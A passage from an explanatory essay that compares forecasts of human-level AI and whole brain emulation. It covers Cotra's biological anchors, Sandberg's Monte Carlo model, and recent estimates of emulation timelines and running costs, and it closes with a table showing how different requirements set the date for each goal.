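| Kurzweil: computers simulate the entire human brain | 2025 | Missed, except for crude models |

The forecasts of AI and of emulation relied on similar hardware trends but turned out very differently. We would expect this if the copying claim is true and the necessity claim is false.

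### From running a brain to training a model

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the cost of a computer that could run a mind. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, instead estimated the cost of training transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how many FLOP the training would take, then forecast the year when cheaper hardware, better algorithms and larger budgets would make it affordable. Nobody knew the number of FLOP, so she took several possible values from biology and called them biological anchors.

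The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up:

(10¹⁵ FLOP/s) × (10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years) = 10²⁴ FLOP

This anchor assumes that a machine can learn about as efficiently as a child, who starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped. Cotra thought this too optimistic, so she raised the figure and gave the anchor a weight of only 5%.

The evolution anchor assumes that developers would have to repeat evolution's whole search. It adds up the computation in every animal's nervous system since neurons first appeared:

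(10¹⁶ seconds) × (10²⁵ FLOP/s across all living animals) = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The animals in that search had senses, bodies and hormones, so the evolution anchor already includes the computing their nervous systems did to manage these. It leaves out the computing needed to simulate the animals' bodies and the world they lived in.

Cotra's other anchors mostly fell between these two. One used the information in the genome, and three used trends in machine learning, with different assumptions about how long a system has to act before it gets feedback. Combining all the anchors gave her a median date of about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

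Developers have already passed the unadjusted lifetime figure. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 20 times that figure, to train GPT-4, released in 2023. GPT-4 could do many things that no child can, but it did not transform the economy, so it evidently lacked a child's efficiency at learning or some other ingredient. The evolution anchor is still several thousand trillion times larger than the amount of computation used to train GPT-4.

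In 2021 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised the whole approach of basing AI forecasts on the brain's computing power, in an essay subtitled *The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can't infer how much one needs from how much the other needs. He noted that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when computers can run on 20 watts. Better algorithms also keep reducing the computation that a given ability requires, so the amount needed isn't fixed.

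Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that he used the anchors mainly as rough bounds. Evolution produced intelligence without any foresight, so engineers should need no more computation than evolution used. That upper bound is reasonable, but it is too high to help much in forecasting the next few decades, so Yudkowsky's objection seems right as far as dates are concerned.

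If we can't use the brain's computing power to show that human-level AI is near, then critics also can't show that it is far away by finding more computation in dendrites or hormones.

### When the last requirement sets the date

Emulation depends on the brain's details and needs several things at once. Sandberg (2014) based a forecast on this in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. A Monte Carlo model draws uncertain quantities at random, calculates the result, and repeats this many times to estimate how often each outcome occurs.

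In each of 100,000 runs, Sandberg's program drew a level of biological detail, a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a future path for computer prices. Together these gave the year when a project could afford the hardware. The program also picked a year within the next 30 when serious work on scanning would begin. Scanning then took about ten years on average, and neuroscience took a much more variable time to learn how to turn a scan into a working model. Emulation arrived when all three were ready:

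emulation year = latest of (hardware year, scanning year, neuroscience year)

Suppose the hardware is ready in 2030, scanning in 2045 and neuroscience in 2050. Emulation then arrives in 2050. If chips improve faster and the hardware is ready in 2027, emulation still arrives in 2050. Finishing the neuroscience ten years sooner would bring emulation forward by only five years, because the scanners would not be ready until 2045.

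Because the timing of each requirement is uncertain, adding requirements also delays the likely date of a brain emulation. If three independent requirements each have an even chance of being ready by 2050, the chance that all three are ready by then is 1 in 8. For an even chance of having all three, each would need about a 79% chance. With a fourth requirement, such as a working substitute for the body, each would need about 84%.

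Sandberg's median date was 2064. A quarter of the successful runs reached emulation by 2053, three quarters by 2080, and only 2.4% before 2040. In another 20% of runs, computers stopped improving before they were good enough for emulation.

Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of the successful runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Faster computers would therefore have brought the date of emulation forward in more than half of those runs, which is a problem for the claim that computing power is not the obstacle. But the shares depend heavily on the inputs. When Sandberg used a different set of historical computer prices, hardware came last in only 32% of runs and neuroscience in 51%.

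Sandberg's assumptions about scanning were also generous. They imply that scanning would be ready by about 2040 on average, and the model puts no limit on the scanning budget. He left out memory because he expected machines to have enough storage long before they had enough processing power, but simulations since then have mostly been limited by memory and communication. The model also has no separate date for a simulated body. He warns that the results mostly combine his own guesses, so the model is more useful for showing how the requirements interact than for its median.

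The last requirement to be met also affects how much warning people would get. If it is hardware, emulations of small animals would appear first, and larger brains would follow as computers improved. If it is neuroscience, the field could seem stuck for decades and then succeed suddenly, with computers already able to run many copies.

### Current estimates for emulation

Schons found the idea of emulating a brain absurd in 2023, when mapping even a mouse brain looked like a 17-year project costing billions. Cheaper ways to image and trace neurons changed his mind. He now expects that some readers of his essay for Asimov Press will live to see a human brain running on a computer, "likely in the next few decades".

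In his more specific forecast, he assumes that someone first emulates a small brain, such as a fly's. A convincing mouse model might then cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s. A human one might cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He calls these figures optimistic and says the human model could arrive 20 to 50 years later than that. The first models would combine data from many brains, so they would not be copies of a particular person.

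The data in Asimov Press allow a forecast in Moravec's style, with recordings in place of computer prices. In the 1980s electrodes could sample about five neurons 200 times per second, or 1,000 measurements per second. Optical methods can now sample a million neurons about 20 times per second, or 20 million. To record a whole human brain 200 times per second would take:

(86 billion neurons) × (200 samples per second) = 1.7 × 10¹³ measurements per second

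The rate grew about 20,000-fold in 40 years and has to grow another 860,000-fold. At the same pace, that would take about 55 years, until around 2080. Schons puts the past growth at only 1,000-fold, which would push the date past 2100. Both dates assume the trend continues, but the difficulty of recording deep inside a large brain could stop it altogether. Schons hopes to avoid this problem by predicting activity from structure, but there is no trend from which to forecast when that will be possible.

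The Allen Institute also says human emulation is "likely a few decades away" and expects it to require a whole data centre and unprecedented funding. For a sense of scale, a human brain has 30 million times the volume of a fruit fly's, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025).

The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* says that experts expect human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest. The date it quotes is Schons's estimate of the late 2040s, so the memo's own figure is a loose reading of that estimate. These forecasts agree partly because they all draw on the 2025 survey that Schons led.

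The wait may also be longer because, according to the memo, most forecasts refer to a model that can run for a few seconds with its synapses fixed. A model that has to learn and remember for days also needs rules for how each type of synapse changes. To find these rules, researchers would have to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and preserve them at different times to see what had changed. Nobody knows how many such measurements would be enough, but a million might cost about $100 million, and 100 million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

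### What it would cost to run one

The memo estimates that one human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s or their equivalent. Memory sets the number, since the model would hold about 1 to 3.5 petabytes. At $2 per hour for each processor, the emulation would cost:

(10,000 to 40,000 processors) × ($2 per hour) = $20,000 to $80,000 per hour

The emulation could run at up to about five times human speed. In the memo's central case, which needs 20,000 processors, an hour of the emulation's work would cost between $8,000 and $40,000. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, so the emulation would cost 40 to 200 times as much.

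The true hardware requirement could easily be higher. The lower figures depend on deleting the weakest synapses without harm, which nobody has shown to be possible for a model of this kind. All the figures are for an event-driven program, and one that updated every synapse at every step would need 400,000 to a million H100s. The calculations are in appendices that the author produced with help from Claude and describes as rough.

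Faster chips may not bring the first emulation any sooner, but hardware matters a good deal once emulation is possible. Cheaper memory would then largely determine whether anyone could afford to employ an emulation. If the cost of running a model halved every two and a half years, an emulation that cost $40,000 an hour in 2026 would cost $200 an hour around 2045.

### If advanced AI comes first

Kurzweil expected work on copying the brain to lead to human-level AI. The memo expects the reverse order. It estimates that if AI as capable as people already existed, a human emulation might follow in a year or somewhat more. AI could take over the tracing of neurons and the design of experiments, but the physical steps would remain:

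1. Learning how neurons and synapses change would take 3 to 12 months, because each batch of neurons needs 1 to 3 months to mature.
2. Scanning a mouse brain and testing the resulting model would take 2 to 4 months.
3. Preparing and scanning a human brain would take another 2 to 4 months.

The steps would take 7 to 20 months in total if they happen one after another and nothing goes seriously wrong. This estimate also assumes enormous spending on equipment. Scanning the human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes, and scanning it in three months would take about four times as many.

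Schons is more sceptical. He expects AI to speed up some parts of the work enormously, but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of steps that depend on one another. If a project needs 16 years of analysis followed by 8 years of laboratory work, an AI system that made the analysis instantaneous would still leave the 8 years of laboratory work. The memo's much shorter timetable depends on running the laboratory work in parallel on a huge scale and getting it right almost at the first attempt.

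In *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, Koene (2024) considers what happens if human-level AI does not arrive before brain emulation. He starts from a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects companies to increase the effective computing power behind AI about 100,000-fold in four years. Growth would then slow, since a company can switch to specialised chips only once and few could spend more than a trillion dollars on a single cluster. Koene argues that if AI has still not matched people by then, progress will depend on new ideas, which may have to come from the brain. He therefore recommends that people who want to hedge against that outcome start on emulation now. He prefers emulation to neuroscience in general because he thinks the missing ideas may concern how different parts of the brain work together.

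Koene is a founder of Carboncopies, so he has an interest in the conclusion. The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring human-level AI forward by only about a day, mainly because neuroscience has contributed so little to AI recently. This only partly answers him, because a hedge is meant to help when the main approach fails, and what neuroscience contributed while that approach was succeeding is weak evidence of what it could offer afterwards. But for his argument to hold, scaling must fail, the missing ideas must be in the brain, and emulation must reveal them faster than engineers find substitutes. The workspace that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude makes his example less convincing, since training produced some integration without drawing on the brain.

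### The same requirements, different forecasts

A forecast based only on hardware gives the same date for every goal. The table starts with hardware ready in 2030 and adds other requirements, using invented dates. A cross means that the goal needs the requirement, and the last row gives the date when everything the goal needs is ready.

| Requirement | Date ready | AI for desk work | Household robot | Emulation of a person |
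|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 2030 | × | × | × |
| Methods for reliable, lasting learning | 2032 | × | × | |
| Data on touch and movement | 2038 | | × | |
| A map of the whole brain | 2045 | | | × |
| Rules for neurons and synapses | 2050 | | | × |
| Matching signals from a body | 2055 | | | × |
| Date for the goal | | 2032 | 2038 | 2055 |

Adding the need for bodily signals moves the forecast for emulation from 2050 to 2055 and doesn't change the other two dates. If someone found a way to record every neuron in a living brain, emulation might come much sooner, but AI for desk work would still arrive in 2032. The robot's date falls between the two because a robot needs senses and control of movement, but they don't have to match a human's.

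A critic who wanted to push back the date for the desk worker as well would have to show that it needs something from the lower rows. The strongest candidate is lasting memory, which current language models lack. If engineers could not make a system learn reliably from experience without first discovering how synapses do it, the date for desk work would move to 2050. So far, though, engineers have found other ways to provide most of the abilities that critics once thought required a brain.

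Critics of these forecasts have a better case when "human-level" means able to do everything people do. The date then depends on when capable robots are built, so a forecast based on computing hardware alone is too early, even if AI doesn't require copying a brain. Much paid work also mixes thinking with handling objects, so AI that worked only through a screen could do only part of many jobs.

Other people expect slow progress for reasons that don't depend on hormones, sensory load or any other part of the brain's complexity. Dettmers argued in 2025 that graphics processors have little room left to improve, and Aschenbrenner expects progress to slow sharply in the 2030s if current spending growth does not produce human-level AI first. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to change the economy because organisations are slow to adopt new technology,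 especially where mistakes are dangerous.

Moravec's central idea has survived well, and this is the best evidence for the hardware forecasters. Hanson's objection that some problems depend on knowledge rather than computing power was reasonable in 1998, and Cyc's long difficulties supported it. Training has since turned many of those problems into computing problems, because a large enough computer can extract the knowledge from text people have written. Training works much less well for a robot's hands, because far less data exists for them.
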